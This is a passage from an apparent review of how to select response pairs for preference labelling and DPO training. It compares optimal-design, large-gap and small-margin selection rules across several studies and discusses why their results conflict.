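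For example, suppose the model's likely responses vary in accuracy with a variance of 4 and in readability with a variance of 1. One pair differs only in accuracy and another differs only in readability, by the same amount. If a share λ of the labels goes to the accuracy pair, the trace is 4/λ + 1/(1 − λ), which is smallest at λ = 2/3. This design therefore assigns two labels to accuracy for each label on readability, while the D-criterion would split them evenly.

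The reward gap does not appear in the formula, so the design does not favour close pairs. Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, so they can treat the weight σ′(Δ) as part of the constant factors. With gaps of up to 4, that weight can vary by a factor of 14, so their design could still use many labels on pairs with an obvious winner. The design does avoid near-duplicates, because small feature differences add little to Σ.

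The trained model doesn't exist before labelling, so the practical version uses the original model in its place. In simulations with known true rewards and Bradley–Terry labels, this version did almost as well as the ideal design and better than choosing pairs uniformly. Choosing responses that the original model produces most often did poorly.

Han and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. The model trained on pairs chosen by their design won more often than one trained on an arbitrary selection. With budgets that large, the two training sets probably shared about half their pairs, which makes the improvement more impressive. But Han and colleagues did not compare their design with entropy selection or the D-criterion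 on this data, so the experiment doesn't show whether ignoring the reward gap helps.

#### Selecting large gaps on purpose

Melikidze and colleagues made a broader comparison, using the pool of answers from 30 language models mentioned earlier. Each selection rule chose one pair of answers per prompt. An AI judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was labelled as preferred. They then used the same pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

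The rules use an ensemble's estimates of each reward and its uncertainty:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest interval for the probability that one answer wins.
- DTS draws two plausible reward functions at random and takes the best answer under each.
- MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of winning, and pairs it with its most dangerous rival.
- DRTS takes the best answer under one plausible reward function and the worst answer under another.
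- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap.

| Rule | Gain of the fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The gains are relative to the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 on the four benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. The two rules that seek large gaps beat random selection by at least these margins on both measures. Over 80% of DRTS's advantage on the four benchmarks came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 (which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model).

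Like Zhao and Jun's rule, DeltaUCB favours pairs with uncertain gaps, but it adds the estimated gap to the uncertainty, whereas their rule subtracts it.

None of the rules in the table selects pairs because they are tied. When uncertainty is equal, InfoMax favours close pairs because the choice curve is steepest at a gap of zero. If the true gap could be 1 higher or lower than its estimate, the probability interval is 0.46 wide for an estimated tie and 0.22 wide for an estimated gap of 2. If the uncertainty for the second pair doubles, its interval widens to 0.48 and InfoMax ranks it above the tie. DTS and MaxMinLCB come closer to testing near-ties, since they often chose two strong answers.

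Melikidze and colleagues suggest that pairs with large gaps give clearer and less noisy training signals than pairs of two strong answers. The content of the answers probably matters too, because DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. When both answers are excellent, training may push the model away from the one that lost.

#### Worth training on, but not worth labelling

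Another rule in the same study, DeltaQwen, used no labels. It always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed the larger model's answer was better. Of all the rules, DeltaQwen produced the largest gain in the fine-tuned model (0.137) and the smallest in the reward model (0.100).

This result distinguishes pairs that are useful to label from pairs that are useful to train on. When a pair has an obvious winner, a label adds almost no information, but the pair can still be excellent for training because it contrasts a good answer with a bad one. A developer who wants such pairs for DPO may not need humans to label them. The reward model, however, has to learn distinctions that comparing the same two models doesn't cover.

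DeltaQwen's success also depended on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, it did considerably worse, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best. Random selection and DTS did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only with large datasets. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs.

#### A study that favours small margins

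Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found the opposite pattern, also using DPO and an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on 10,000 labelled pairs, had it generate eight answers to each of up to 20,000 new prompts, and selected pairs by the difference in the model's implicit reward. A separate reward model supplied the labels. Training on pairs with the smallest differences gave better results than training on randomly selected pairs, and training on pairs with the largest differences gave worse results, whether that reward model or GPT-4 was the judge.

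They also ranked pairs by margin across the whole set of prompts. Adding the remaining 5,000 pairs to the 15,000 with the largest margins improved the model significantly, but adding the remaining 5,000 to the 15,000 with the smallest margins made it worse. Over several rounds of training, selecting the smallest margins kept improving the model, while random selection brought little or no gain. Spending more of the labelling budget in the early rounds also helped.

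The pairs with small margins were probably not all near-ties. When Yang and colleagues chose the pair with the largest margin for each prompt, the model's preference matched the labeller's on only 63% of pairs, compared with 55% when they chose the smallest. A large predicted margin was therefore weak evidence of a large difference in quality. It also means that training has already moved the model a long way towards one answer. DPO then changes the model little if the label matches the model's preference, and a lot if it doesn't, but in that case the label may be wrong.

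### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what they tried to improve, who supplied the labels and which pairs were available:

| Study | What it tested | Who labelled | Available pairs | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Predicting held-out labels, best of 8 | People, once per pair | An existing dataset | Interval width minus gap |
| Park and Collins | Ordering close and wide pairs | Simulated users | Any two robot settings in sequence | Boundary Lookahead |
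| Shen and colleagues | Ranking, best of 500 | A reward model | 10 responses per prompt | Weighted D-criterion |
| Han and colleagues | DPO training | People, once per pair | An existing dataset | Their design, against an arbitrary selection |
| Melikidze and colleagues | DPO training, reward model | An AI judge | Answers from 30 models | Large gaps |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO training | A reward model | 8 answers from the model in training | Small margins |

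The study by Melikidze and colleagues gives the best evidence that the goal matters, because it used the same judge and 30 models throughout. Compared with random selection, InfoMax lowered the fine-tuned model's gain by 0.030 but raised the reward model's by 0.019, which was just short of their significance threshold. DeltaQwen's ranking changed even more, from first to last. A rule that works well for learning what people prefer can therefore work poorly for choosing the text that a language model trains on.

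Melikidze and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained with DPO and used AI labels, so the goal cannot explain why they disagree. The available pairs are a more likely reason. Thirty models of very different sizes provide many pairs of one excellent and one poor answer, while eight answers from one model are much more alike. Among such similar answers, the largest predicted margin may reflect an error in the prediction more than a difference in quality. The two studies also measured gaps differently, one with a separate ensemble and the other with the model's own implicit reward. Applying both measures to both pools of answers could show whether the pool or the measure matters more.

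Uncertainty sampling also works better on some pools than others. It did worst in Zhao and Jun's simulation, where 40% of the pairs were near-duplicates, but on Anthropic's data it eventually came close to their own method. In Shen and colleagues' study, the labeller and the rules stayed the same, but entropy selection improved most when the pool included pairs from different prompts.

None of these six studies changed the labeller while keeping the goal and the pool fixed, so we can't tell how much of the conflict comes from the labels. The closest test is Zhou and Biyik's, described earlier, where information gain beat random selection with simulated labels but not with crowdworkers' labels. However, Melo and colleagues' BAL-PM did reduce the number of human labels needed to predict preferences between summaries.

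Human labels would probably change the ranking of selection rules most for developers who want every pair in the right order. These developers need labels on difficult trade-offs, and they need many more of them if people choose more randomly there than Bradley–Terry predicts. Developers who select pairs with large gaps for DPO depend much less on how people choose near a tie, because few of their pairs are close.
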